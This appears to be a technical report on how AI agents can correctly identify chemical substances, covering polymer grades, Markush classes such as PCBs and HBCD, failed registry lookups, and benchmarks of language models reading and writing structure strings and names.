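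That suggests keeping the measurements beside the structure string instead of inside it. *Naming, Classifying, and Comparing Polymers in the Era of Data Science* (2021) describes PolyDAT, a data format for the characterisation data that BigSMILES omits. According to *Interfacial Intelligence for Polymer Brushes*, a 2026 review, neither PSMILES nor BigSMILES fully captures the set of chains that a synthesis produces.

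The table compares how well each identifier separates PEG's two grades from each other, and PEG from ethylene oxide.

| Identifier | PEG 400 from PEG 3350? | PEG from ethylene oxide? |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number | No | Yes |
| UNII for the grade | Yes | Yes |
| Polymer InChIKey (2017), whole | No | Yes |
| Polymer InChIKey (2017), first block | No | No |
| BigSMILES | No | Yes |
| G-BigSMILES with a weight distribution | Yes | Yes |

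### What a request for a polymer must contain

*Challenges and Vision for Standardization of Biopolymer Data Sets for Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that BigSMILES cover stereochemistry, branching, molecular-weight distribution and the sequence of units. An agent that buys or doses a polymer needs much the same information, plus the end groups and the grade. The list below is an inference from the cases above, since no standard sets out what such an agent must check.

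| Attribute | PEG 3350 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat unit, as a structure | –CH2–CH2–O– | The formula C2H4O also fits polyvinyl alcohol |
| End groups | Hydroxyl at both ends | The supplier sends methoxy-PEG |
| Average molecular weight, and which average | 3,350, number average | The supplier sends liquid PEG 400 |
| Dispersity | Close to 1 | The sample contains more very short or very long chains than the task allows |
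| Shape of the chains | Linear | The supplier sends a four-armed PEG of the same weight |
| Proportions and order of units | Only one kind of unit | A copolymer arrives with the wrong balance of units |
| Stereochemistry | None in the chain | For polypropylene, the sticky form replaces the stiff one |
| Grade and impurity limits | Pharmaceutical | The material contains too much ethylene oxide, dioxane or diethylene glycol |

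A chemist who wants a polymer's end groups to react needs its molecular weight both to order the right grade and to calculate how much to use. Ten grams of PEG 400 contain about 25 millimoles of chains, while ten grams of PEG 3350 contain only about 3. Using the wrong grade would change the amount of reactive material about eightfold, even if the chemist weighed it correctly.

For a medicine, the agent also needs to know the product code and what the medicine is for. The usual adult dose of PEG 3350 for constipation is 17 g a day, but a four-litre bowel preparation such as GoLYTELY contains 236 g, along with salts to replace those the patient loses. Both products contain the same polymer, with the same UNII, so an agent that checked only the ingredient could not tell whether 236 g was correct or nearly 14 times the intended dose.

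## What if an instruction names a class of molecules?

The name of a class of molecules, such as "polychlorinated biphenyls" or "penicillins", can mean one member, any member or every member, depending on the instruction. It is less definite than a name like PEG, whose buyer wants the whole mixture of chain lengths in the bottle. A registry may have an identifier for the class, but that identifier doesn't show which meaning the requester intended.

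### How patents describe a class

Chemists often define a class with a Markush structure, a drawing that combines a fixed scaffold with variable positions labelled R1, R2 and so on. Text beside the drawing lists what each label can stand for. The structure is named after Eugene Markush, a dye manufacturer whose 1924 US patent covered dyes made from aniline, its homologues or its halogenated derivatives. Such a claim protects a whole family of compounds without listing them. It can also hide from competitors which member the company intends to use.

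Three variable positions with ten options each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 molecules, if every combination gives a different molecule. A program could easily list those, but real claims can cover far more. Strohmeyer, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *MarkushGrapher-2*, reproduce a claim in which seven positions can each be, among other things, a "C1 to C10 alkyl group". An alkyl group is a straight or branched chain of carbon atoms joined by single bonds, with hydrogen everywhere else. There are 879 alkyl groups with one to ten carbons, not counting stereoisomers, so filling the seven positions with alkyl groups alone allows about 4 × 10²⁰ combinations. A claim that specifies only "alkyl" sets no maximum length, so the class has no limit.

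### Identity and membership

A lookup combines two questions: which substance the requester means, and whether a given substance belongs to the class. One identifier answers both for a single compound such as aspirin, but when the instruction names a class, the agent may be able to tell whether a substance belongs to it without knowing which member the requester wants.

An instruction might define a class as a benzene ring with one variable position, R, which can be hydrogen, chlorine or methyl. The members are benzene, chlorobenzene and toluene. To test toluene, a program finds the ring, identifies the attached methyl group, and confirms that methyl is on the list. Bromobenzene fails because bromine isn't on the list.

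The same method works when the list is too long to write out. To test for "C1 to C10 alkyl", a program counts the carbons and checks that the group has no rings, double bonds or other elements. It can also test for plain "alkyl", which is an infinite class. The size of a class therefore matters mainly when the agent has to list the members or choose one. Imprecise wording is a bigger obstacle to testing membership. For example, "lower alkyl" means up to four carbons in some patents and up to six in others, so the program needs the definition from the relevant patent.

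### Polychlorinated biphenyls

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, are a class with a precise structural rule. Each PCB consists of two joined benzene rings with one to ten chlorine atoms and no other substituents. Each ring has five free positions, which allow 20 distinct chlorine patterns, counting the one with no chlorine. Two rings combine in 210 ways (20 × 21 ÷ 2), and excluding the molecule with no chlorine leaves the 209 members, or congeners, that Baskaran and colleagues cite. PCB 150, which has six chlorines, fits the rule, but a breakdown product with a hydroxyl group in place of one chlorine doesn't.

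The right use of the rule depends on the instruction, as these invented examples show.

| Instruction | What the agent has to decide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Order PCB 150" | Which substance to order | That congener's identifier |
| "Reject any oil that contains PCBs" | Whether each compound in the oil is a PCB | The structural rule |
| "Report total PCBs" | Which congeners count towards the total | The list in the test method or regulation |
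| "Order a PCB standard" | Which congener or mixture the requester wants | An answer from the requester |

Comparing codes would fail for the oil. The class has the CAS number 1336-36-3, but each congener has its own number. An agent that searched a laboratory report for the class number could miss PCB 150 and accept the oil.

Even this class can change with context. Laboratories often measure seven "indicator" congeners instead of all 209. European Union rules on PCB disposal also cover polychlorinated terphenyls, which have three rings, so a program that applied the two-ring rule would miss them.

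### Hexabromocyclododecane

The name of the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD) doesn't fix the positions of its bromines, so it could refer to any of dozens of structures. Baskaran and colleagues report 77 possible structures, but a direct count gives 50. There are 924 ways to choose six of the 12 carbons, and treating rotated or flipped rings as the same molecule reduces these to 50.

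Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, HBCD has a much narrower meaning. According to Baskaran and colleagues, the supporting documents refer mainly to six common stereoisomers of a single structure, 1,2,5,6,9,10-hexabromocyclododecane. These form three mirror-image pairs, which chemists label alpha, beta and gamma.

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent whether a foam meets the Stockholm Convention's restrictions on HBCD. The agent finds the CAS number 25637-99-4 and, as the identifier check requires, passes on the number instead of the name. This step prevents confusion for aspirin, but here it drops the words "Stockholm Convention", which had narrowed the class. A later step might search for that number in a laboratory report that lists gamma-HBCD under its own number, 134237-52-8, find no match and clear the foam.

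Greek letters add another risk, because some software doesn't recognise them. If the γ disappears from "γ-HBCD", a measurement of one pair of stereoisomers looks like a measurement of HBCD as a whole.

Baskaran and colleagues advise checking that a database record is as specific as the substance before copying other identifiers from it. For HBCD, the agent also has to keep the treaty and the list of isomers with the number, because the number doesn't include them.

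### Notations for variable structures

A program can test whether a molecule belongs to a class only if it has a machine-readable definition of that class. Strohmeyer and colleagues report that only two databases, MARPAT and DWPIM, index Markush structures, and that both are proprietary and compiled by hand. An agent without access to them has to work from the patent itself.

The usual text format is CXSMILES, an extension of SMILES from the software company ChemAxon. For example, this string describes a carbon atom attached to a variable group called Rv:

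`C[*] |$;Rv$|`

The asterisk holds the group's place. The list between the dollar signs gives each atom's label in order. Nothing comes before the semicolon because the carbon has no label. If a program reorders the atoms but not the list, the label ends up on the wrong atom. Other fields can list several atoms that a group may bond to, which is useful when a name doesn't give the position. The string doesn't define Rv, so the agent also needs the accompanying text.

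Variable groups can also be lost during data transfer. *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns* reports that importing structures into databases has inadvertently removed undefined substituents. If a benzene ring with one variable position lost its substituent this way, the remaining string would represent benzene, a real compound and a carcinogen.

The InChI project has been working on two notations of its own. Goodman (2022), in *Markush and Variability*, gives a MarkInChI for the benzene example above, shortened here at the dots:

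`MarkInChI=1B/C6H5Zz/…<>C!Cl!H`

The part before the `<>` is a benzene ring with `Zz`, the placeholder atom also used for polymers. The part after it gives the three options: methyl (written `C`), chlorine and hydrogen. A larger example in the same slides has six variable positions and covers 128 structures.

MarkInChI doesn't yet give each class a single string. For example, one chemist could describe toluene, ethylbenzene and propylbenzene as a benzene ring with a methyl, ethyl or propyl group. Another could include the first carbon of the side chain in the scaffold and attach hydrogen, methyl or ethyl to it. Goodman shows that these descriptions have different MarkInChIs, even though they cover the same three molecules, and leaves open which should be canonical. Stereochemistry is also a difficulty. Swapping two identical placeholders at one end of a double bond changes nothing, but if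 one becomes chlorine and the other fluorine, two different arrangements can exist.

The other notation, VInChI, compresses a list of known molecules into one string. Goodman's example combines eight isomers with the formula C17H36. VInChI suits a closed list, such as the 209 PCBs, better than an open-ended claim.

Chemistry International (2022) reported that experimental programs were available for this work. However, the InChI Trust's undated project page, *InChI Markush*, describes MarkInChIs as "currently hand-crafted by artisans" and lists searching a database for members of a class as a task still to do. According to the Trust's *Variability/Positional Isomers*, a separate group is still assembling test cases for variable positions, the kind of ambiguity in HBCD's name. An agent therefore can't yet rely on InChI to identify a class.

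Curated lists are often more practical. The US Environmental Protection Agency's CompTox Chemicals Dashboard links some generic structures to "Markush children", which are specific members with their own records. A match on such a list is good evidence of membership, but a missing entry is only weak evidence against it, because curators can link only chemicals that are already in the database.

### How well do machines read Markush structures?

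To test whether a molecule belongs to a class defined in a patent, a program needs both the drawing and the definitions of its labels. MarkushGrapher-2, a system that Strohmeyer and colleagues built to read both, got the drawing right for 56% of 103 patent images, the table of definitions right for 22%, and both right for 13%. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 3%, 8% and 0% on the same measures. About 95% of the strings from MarkushGrapher-2 were chemically valid, so checking validity alone would have let many wrong ones through.

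Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026), in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*, found that the earlier scoring method was too lenient because it could accept an answer that swapped R1 and R2, which changes the class if the two labels have different options. Their stricter score requires every atom, label and attachment point to match. The table gives the percentage of structures each system read correctly on three sets of patent images. The result for their own system, MarkushGlyph, comes from a majority vote over eight attempts.

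| System | 878 images | 103 images | 74 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkushGlyph | 54.7 | 64.1 | 56.8 |
| MarkushGrapher-2 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.2 | 40.8 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

The 41.9% may understate MarkushGrapher-2's performance, because Andonian and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published result on that set. Some of Claude's errors came from unfamiliarity with the notation, since a short description of the format raised its score on the largest set to 25.9%. Even the stricter score doesn't cover the text that defines the labels, so the share of classes a program could use is probably lower than these figures. For drawings of single molecules, a separate model from the same team reached 93.8%.

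Even after reading the class correctly, the agent must still fill in the variable positions. In *R-GroundBench*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models a scaffold as a text string and an instruction such as "Replace R1 with 4-methylphenyl". GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right molecule in 44.6% of cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so in 50.7%. A program that looked up the group's name in a table and attached the group to the scaffold reached 88.0%. The test used only 22 groups, so a complete table would be harder to build for real patents. The program failed completely when the instructions described a group without naming it, whereas GPT-5.5 got 38.4% of those right. This suggests using code when the instruction names the group.

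Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could reject every option in a multiple-choice question. When all the candidate molecules contained structural errors, GPT-4.1, an older model, correctly chose "none of the above" 76.2% of the time. An agent that asks a model to choose among possible members of a class should therefore check the chosen molecule against the class definition.

### Replacing a class with a typical member

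An agent that can't find a structure for a class could use a well-known member instead. Risk assessors do something similar with complex mixtures, whose constituents often belong to one class. According to *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns*, a known constituent can represent the whole mixture in tests if it can be isolated, is present at a relevant concentration and represents the worst case.

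To represent a class with specific structures, assessors can use the most abundant constituent, one of median chain length, or the shortest and longest chains as the two ends of a range. The choice should depend on the purpose of the assessment. PCB 153, for instance, is usually among the most abundant PCBs in human tissue but has little of the dioxin-like toxicity of PCB 126, so using it to estimate that kind of toxicity for all PCBs could seriously underestimate the risk. The review therefore recommends that assessors state their reasons and uncertainties when they group substances.

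An agent that silently replaces the name of a class with one of its members changes the instruction. Suppose a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillins, and a doctor orders Augmentin, which contains amoxicillin. If the agent has replaced "penicillins" with penicillin G, it will compare the identifiers of penicillin G and amoxicillin, find no match and let the order through. It should instead test whether amoxicillin contains the ring system that all penicillins share, or consult a curated list of penicillins.

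The agent may choose one member of the class if the requester will accept any of them. It should still record the class beside its choice, so that a colleague who finds the chosen product out of stock can see that another member would do.

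## What happens when a name or molecule is in no registry?

When a lookup finds nothing, the agent learns only that this name, searched by this rule, matched no entry in this registry. The name may be wrong, the search too strict or the registry incomplete. A search for a compound that a chemist first made last week can return the same empty result as a search for a drug that doesn't exist.

### Why a lookup fails

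The evidence that separates the likely causes has to come from outside the lookup.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "Zorfan" for Zofran | A registered name with nearly the same spelling, whose dose and purpose fit the request |
| New compound | A molecule made last week | A structure, a synthesis procedure or measurements from the laboratory |
| In-house code | `UCD01234567-A` | A match in the issuing company's own database |
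| Invented name | "dimicillin" | No source except text that a language model wrote |
| Gap in the registry | 6-OH BDE-68, searched by its published name | An entry in another registry, or one that a structure search finds |

An empty result is only weak evidence that a substance doesn't exist. *Building an R&D chemical registration system* (Martin, Monge and colleagues, 2012) describes how the tobacco company Philip Morris International moved its scientists' compound lists into one database. Software that converts names into structures handled about 70% of 7,372 names correctly and another 7% with warnings, but didn't recognise the other 23%, about 1,700 names. Most of these presumably belonged to real compounds, because they came from the literature and the company's own working lists. Chemists then searched PubChem, ChemSpider (another public database) and Google by hand, and looked up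 CAS numbers in SciFinder where they had them. Converting the names took one specialist months.

Baskaran and colleagues note that even the largest databases, which contain hundreds of millions of chemicals, have no match for many of the signals that instruments detect in environmental samples.

In-house codes are common because companies number a compound long before it has a name. Venetoclax, a leukaemia drug, was ABT-199 at one of the companies that developed it and GDC-0199 at another. A few letters followed by digits suggest that a name is such a code. A code with only digits is riskier because a lookup that should fail can return a false match. If a company's number for a compound is 2244 and the agent looks that up as a PubChem compound number, it will retrieve aspirin.

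The agent's own model can also invent a name. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which tested models on China's pharmacist licensing examination, reports that several of them made up drug names when answering obscure or detailed questions. An agent should therefore keep the original request and search it for the name. If the name appears only in text the model wrote, the model may have invented or altered it.

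A web search can mislead the agent. Before testing their invented drug names, Mo and colleagues searched Google for each one and found none listed as a medicine. "Dimicillin" now appears in their paper, so an agent that only counted search results could conclude that the drug exists. It could make the same mistake with "bixonimania", a disease that a researcher in Sweden made up to test AI systems and that Scientific American covered in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The agent has to check whether a page describes a real substance or discusses an invented one.

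### How approximate search produces a false match

Many search services handle misspellings by looking for similar names. The US National Library of Medicine's programming interface for RxNorm offers exact, normalised and approximate name searches. An exact search requires identical text, while a normalised search ignores differences such as capital letters and punctuation. An approximate search scores and ranks the entries whose names are closest to the request. The score measures the similarity of the text, not the probability that the entry is the right drug, and a name with no entry can still resemble the names of several other entries.

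A simple measure of similarity shows the problem. Count the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Then

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

RxNorm has its own scoring method, so its figures would differ from these.

| Requested name | Similar entry | Edits | Similarity | Same drug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simethacone | simethicone | 1 | 91% | Yes |
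| escitalopram | citalopram | 2 | 83% | No |
| dimicillin | ampicillin | 3 | 70% | No |
| Zorfan | Zofran | 2 | 67% | Yes |

A threshold low enough to correct "Zorfan" would also turn the invented "dimicillin" into ampicillin, a real antibiotic. Some programs count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit, which raises the score for "Zorfan" to 83%. But escitalopram and citalopram also score 83% when compared with each other. If the registry lacked escitalopram, an agent that accepted 83% matches could replace it with citalopram.

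Once the agent passes on citalopram's code, nothing in the later steps shows that the match was a guess. The agent should therefore record which kind of search found the entry, and treat an approximate match as a suggestion until it has compared the record with the request.

### Predicting that no entry matches

Entity linking is the task of matching names in a text to database entries. Researchers treat "no matching entry", often written NIL, as a possible answer. A program can return NIL when its best candidate scores below a threshold, rank NIL as a candidate alongside the real entries, or use a separate model to decide whether any candidate fits. A threshold based on spelling alone has the weakness shown above, so it helps to compare the surrounding text too.

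To test whether a program correctly answers NIL (no match), researchers need names that are missing from the database. They can take names that were added recently and search for them in an older edition. A developer could test an identifier check similarly by deleting some drugs from a copy of the registry and counting how often the agent returns a similar drug instead of reporting no match.

Lu and colleagues built misspelling detectors that do a narrower version of this task. The table compares the best of them with a dictionary that treats every unlisted name as a misspelling. The comparison uses 1,922 nursing-home names that were missing from the training data, and the counts are calculated from the reported rates.

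| | Dictionary | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled names flagged, out of 765 | 762 | 595 |
| Correct names wrongly flagged, out of 1,157 | about 800 | about 350 |

The dictionary found almost every misspelling, but more than half of its alarms were false. The detector more than halved the false alarms but missed 170 misspellings.

New brand names are probably the hardest cases. On generic names, 82% of the detector's alarms were correct, compared with 46% on brand names, which don't follow the standard endings. Lu and colleagues looked at 100 names from the wider nursing-home set that every method got wrong. Ninety-nine were correct names flagged as misspellings, including Veozah, a brand of fezolinetant, and more than 20 branded vaccines. The other was "Cyanocobalamine", a misspelling with an extra final "e" that every method missed.

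A general-purpose language model may do as well as a specialised detector on untidy records. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored lower than the specialised models on 2,000 names based on RxNorm, with an F1 score of 0.721 against 0.855 for the best of them. On 200 names from nursing homes, however, GPT-4o did best on most measures. That sample is small, and the result may not hold for other records.

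How often a name occurs in past records can also help show whether it is misspelled. In the nursing-home data, Lu and colleagues found no misspelled drug names among 2,138 frequent names, but 799 (48%) among 1,665 rare ones. An agent with access to such records could be fairly confident that a common name missing from its registry is not a misspelling. Rare names are harder to judge, because a newly approved drug's name is also rare at first.

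Spelling detectors can't identify invented names. "Dimicillin" looks like a correctly spelled antibiotic name, so a detector could well accept it. The dictionary would flag it, but as a misspelling, which might prompt the agent to look for the "right" spelling.

### How language models respond to invented names

When a registry has no entry, a developer might let the agent ask its language model whether the drug exists. Mo and colleagues' experiment with made-up drug names shows why the answer is weak evidence. The names joined invented stems to real drug-name endings. The endings came from the American Medical Association's list of 655 standard drug-name parts, and the stems appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary.

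In the multiple-choice test, the options were the definition that fits the ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended test, the models answered questions such as whether the drug worked for a particular condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real. Its judgements matched human annotators' judgements in 92% of 300 cases.

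The table shows how often three small open models treated a name as a real medicine in the open-ended test. The figures for real names are averages calculated from the study's breakdown.

| Model | Real names | Invented names with a real ending |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 86% | 71% |

If half of the names that fail a lookup belong to real drugs, a name that Meditron accepts has about a 55% chance of being real, and a name that Qwen accepts has about a 67% chance. In practice, a model's acceptance would probably be even weaker evidence, because real drugs missing from a registry tend to be less familiar than the ones in this test.

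Meditron, a version of Qwen with additional medical training, accepted invented drug names about twice as often as Qwen did. So medical training doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising that a drug doesn't exist.

A model's failure to recognise a name isn't good evidence that the name is invented, either. Of the 653 real drug names in the study, 37 never appeared in OLMo's training text. Asking the models to think through the evidence before answering made them accept fewer invented names but reject slightly more real ones.

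Cautious wording in the answers didn't help separate real drugs from invented ones. The team checked how often a model expressed uncertainty in answers that treated a name as real.

| Model | Uncertain about real names | Uncertain about invented names with a real ending |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Meditron3-7B | 41.9% | 33.6% |

All three models expressed uncertainty slightly less often about the invented drugs. An agent that stopped only when the model expressed uncertainty would therefore miss most of the invented names that the model accepted.

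Models also accepted invented names when the question didn't mention a disease, as in "What is dimicillin?" Some accepted "tablecillin", which joins an everyday word to a drug ending. The ten models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the problem extends beyond small open models.

Asking a model for another name to search is also risky. Mo and colleagues found that models asked about invented drugs commonly treated the name as an alias or brand name of a real drug. The agent could then look up that drug and find a genuine record.

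This can happen with real names too. When OLMo was asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, it gave the drug's other name as ABT-199, which is the code for venetoclax. An agent that failed to find seliciclib and searched for ABT-199 instead would retrieve the wrong drug, and the lookup would appear to have succeeded.

Language models may mistake a name for a drug even when it has no drug-like ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can recognise made-up medications. According to Mo and colleagues, models in that study mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Appearing in a medication list suggests that a name is a drug, whatever the name looks like.

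Models respond similarly to other invented medical details. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and prompt.

A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, but even with the prompt it elaborated on 23% of the invented details, down from 53%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference. These figures don't measure errors with drug names, and newer models may do better, but error rates this high make a prompt alone a poor substitute for a registry lookup.

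### What a computed identifier gives a new molecule

A computed identifier needs no registration, so two laboratories that independently draw the same new structure will normally get the same standard InChIKey. If a database adds the compound years later, a search for the old key should still find it. The agent should use software to calculate the identifier, because a language model can make mistakes when it writes one itself.

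The identifier doesn't provide the name other people use. Software can generate a systematic name from the structure, as Martin and colleagues' system does overnight for each new entry. But a search for that name won't find an earlier report that identified the compound only as "compound 7b" or by a company code.

The identifier doesn't provide hazard data either. If a safety search for the new key finds nothing, nobody has filed data under that key, but the compound may still be dangerous. Martin and colleagues' system also predicts properties such as toxicity from the structure. An agent that reports these values should label them as predictions, so that nobody mistakes them for test results.

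A valid identifier also doesn't prove that the structure is right. Baskaran and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives "1,2,4-trichloro-3-(2,4,6-trichlorophenyl)benzene" as an IUPAC name for the insecticide DDT. This name describes PCB 150, which the paper discusses elsewhere. Software would convert the name into a valid InChI for the wrong pollutant. Comparing the formulas would reveal the mistake, because DDT is C14H9Cl5 and PCB 150 is C12H4Cl6.

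Checking a compound's formula can't reveal an error in its published structure if the correct structure contains the same atoms. In 2014, chemists at the Scripps Research Institute reported that the published structure of TIC10, an experimental cancer drug, was wrong. They made the compound as published and found that it was inactive. The active drug had the same formula, but its rings were joined differently. An agent that ordered the compound from the published structure would have received the inactive one, and checking its formula or molecular weight wouldn't have revealed the error. Only measurements on a sample, such as an X-ray crystal structure, can show that its molecules match the published structure.

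The agent should store the full InChI with the InChIKey, because nobody can recover the structure from a key that no database holds. At best, a chemist who suspects a structure can calculate its key and check whether it matches the stored one. The key also has no check digit, so when a search returns nothing, the agent can't tell from the key alone whether it was mistyped or belongs to a new molecule. If the sender includes the InChI, the receiving program can recalculate the key and detect a typing error.

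### How a company numbers its own compounds

Companies that handle many unregistered compounds often run their own registry. The registry Martin and colleagues built at Philip Morris International assigns codes at three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | The neutral structure, without salts or water | `UCD01234567` |
| Substance | The neutral form, or one particular salt or hydrate | The molecule code plus a letter, such as `UCD01234567-A` |
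| Batch | One sample, one identification by mass spectrometry or one literature reference | A separate serial code |

The molecule code lets a chemist find everything the company knows about the acid, whichever salt the work involved. The substance code gives the molecular weight of the specific form being weighed out. The acid's molecular weight is 85.06. Its sodium salt has a sodium atom in place of one hydrogen, so the system would calculate 85.06 − 1.01 + 22.99 = 107.04. An agent that used the acid's molecular weight to measure out the salt would supply about 20% too little of the compound.

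Before assigning a code, the system redraws each structure according to fixed rules. For example, it neutralises charged acids and treats tautomers as the same molecule. If the structure is already in the database, the system adds a new batch to the existing entry instead of creating a second one. A chemist reviews every submission before it enters the main database. An agent could prepare submissions and leave the approval to the chemist.

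The company's codes can also distinguish materials that an InChI can't. Mixtures of the same two mirror-image molecules in ratios of 50:50 and 30:70 may have different properties, so each ratio gets its own code. The system still calculates InChI and SMILES strings for searching outside databases, but it uses the company's code and a detailed drawing to establish identity.

A compound can get a code even if nobody knows its structure. If an unidentified substance keeps appearing in the company's chemical analyses, a chemist can register it as "No Structure" so that colleagues who find it again can use the same code. If somebody later works out the structure, the reviewer moves the batch to the correct molecule, and can do the same when a chemist has drawn a structure wrongly. The system records each change and archives old entries without deleting them.

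Because of these corrections, an agent should store the batch code and look up the molecule again before each use. If it stores only the original molecule code, it could keep using a structure that the company has since corrected.

Outside suppliers and databases can't interpret the company's codes, so to order more of a compound or search for its hazards, the agent has to send the InChI or another identifier they can use. If the agent has only a "No Structure" code, it can't order the compound by structure, but it can still direct a colleague to the right sample.

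## How accurately do language models read and write structure strings?

An agent that finds no registry entry for a substance might use its language model to write a structure string, or to work out what a string it already has represents. Several teams have measured how often models get such tasks right, mostly with SMILES and without chemistry software.

### Writing a structure from a common name

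A common name such as "quinine" contains no information about the molecule's atoms, so a model can write the structure only if it learned that structure in training. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 single-step questions. Each model answered every question eight times. Software converted the SMILES answers to a standard form before comparing them with the reference, so a model didn't lose marks for starting a string at a different atom.

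The models wrote the correct SMILES for a common name 29.4% to 56.6% of the time, depending on the model. They did better when asked for the IUPAC name, a systematic name built from the structure (such as "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" for aspirin), getting 44.5% to 78.8% right. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because Hu and colleagues used a language model to mark text answers, and it may have been more lenient than the software that checked the SMILES.

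These figures come from few molecules, because only 30 of the 50 questions test structures and those 30 cover both tasks. Asking each question eight times reduces the effect of chance on a model's answers but doesn't add molecules. The averages also don't show whether a model that scored 50% got half of the structures right consistently or got each one right half of the time. Hu and colleagues say that experts and standard software score close to perfect on such questions, but they give no figures.

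A newly made compound has no common name, and a laboratory notebook may record only the reaction that produced it, so its structure may have to be worked out from context. The harder part of the same benchmark, with 203 questions mainly about organic chemistry, includes questions that require this. Gemini 3 Pro earned 20.2% of the points on them, and GPT-5 earned 7.8%. Human experts also struggled, earning 36.3% of the points on the whole set, compared with 27.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model.

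Hu and colleagues conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck for models in chemistry, because scores on SMILES answers account for about 82% of the variation in total scores. That link is partly a result of how the test allots points. Questions that involve writing a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, so a model that writes structures badly can't score well overall.

### Translating between strings and systematic names

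A systematic name lists the parts of a molecule and where they attach, so a model can in principle derive it from the SMILES of a compound it has never seen. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested this as part of ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions generated by a program. The researchers gave models the SMILES of 100 drug-like molecules and asked for the IUPAC names.

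One molecule can have several valid systematic names. Earlier tests often accepted only the one in PubChem, whereas Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that OPSIN, a program that converts names into structures, turned back into the right molecule. GPT-4o named none of the 100 molecules correctly. Of three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, o3-mini named 29 correctly, DeepSeek-R1 30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44. With only 100 molecules, these three scores each have a margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points.

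Rings that share atoms caused many of the errors. In a further test, Runcie and colleagues asked for the names of simple ring systems with three halogen atoms attached, using 20 molecules for each system. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini correctly named all of the benzenes and pyridines, which have one ring, but 40% of the naphthalenes and 25% of the quinolines, which have two fused rings and more complicated numbering rules. Such mistakes can be hard to spot because a wrong position number often gives a valid name for another compound, as with 4-hydroxyquinoline and 8-hydroxyquinoline.

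*SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on another 100 molecules, with much lower scores for general-purpose models. The table gives the percentage of correct structures in each direction.

| System | SMILES to IUPAC name | IUPAC name to SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 33 |
| ChemDFM-v2.0, a chemistry model | 38 | 78 |
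| STOUT, a translation program | 30 | 59 |
| OPSIN | – | 98 |

Both naming tests included o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, correctly named at most 2% of the molecules in either test. The gap between the tests appears with o3-mini, which correctly named 1% of the molecules in Shen and colleagues' test and 10% to 29% in ChemIQ, depending on its reasoning setting. Both teams converted the names into structures before comparing them, so strict name matching doesn't explain the gap. If Shen and colleagues had required the exact reference name, GPT-5 would have scored 1% instead of 6%.

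A more likely cause is how the studies treated stereochemistry. Runcie and colleagues removed it from every molecule, so the models never had to specify it. Shen and colleagues compared InChIKeys, which normally include it, so a name with one wrong R or S label would fail their test. Their examples contain molecules with several stereocentres.

ChemIQ's molecules were also easier than many that an agent might encounter, because Runcie and colleagues excluded charged molecules, uncommon ring systems and anything with more than 30 non-hydrogen atoms.

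Reasoning effort may also matter. In ChemIQ, o3-mini used about 1,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per molecule at its lowest setting and about 18,000 at its highest. Shen and colleagues gave all the language models the same limit on answer length but don't state o3-mini's reasoning setting. o3-mini scored 10% in ChemIQ even at its lowest setting, so reasoning effort probably isn't the whole explanation. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

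In Shen and colleagues' test, every system that worked in both directions was better at turning a name into a SMILES than at turning a SMILES into a name. None of the language models came close to OPSIN, a rule-based program. But OPSIN's 98% score applies to systematic names, and such programs do worse on mixed lists like the one at Philip Morris International.

ChemDFM's scores suggest that training on chemistry helps with translation. But some of the test molecules may have been in its training data, since Shen and colleagues describe removing overlaps only for their own model.

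### Reading a string

Translation requires a model to get the whole molecule right, and some smaller tasks are easier. Cai, Bai and colleagues tested three skills in *MolLangBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 86.2% at recognising features of a molecule, 85.5% at editing a structure as instructed, and 43.0% at generating a structure from a description. A model that often fails to write a whole molecule correctly could therefore still give an agent useful answers about parts of it.

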